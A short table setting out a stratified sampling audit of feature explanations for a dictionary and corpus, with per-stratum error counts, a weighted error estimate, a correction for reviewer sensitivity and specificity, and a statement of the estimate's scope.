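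| Strata | Machine score, with cut-offs fixed before review: 20,000, 50,000 and 30,000 features |
| Selection | Random within strata, one feature at a time; 600 reviews planned in advance |
| Verdicts | 75 of 150, 60 of 300 and 6 of 150 wrong |
| Weighted estimate | 21.2% rejected, 95% interval 18.3–24.1% |
| Reviewer error | Sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, measured on 100 explanations each |
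| Corrected estimate | 19.1% wrong, 95% interval 13.6–24.5% |
| Machine predictions | None in the estimate; otherwise name the judge, its training data and the weight λ |
| Scope | The average for this dictionary and corpus, with no guarantee for single features |
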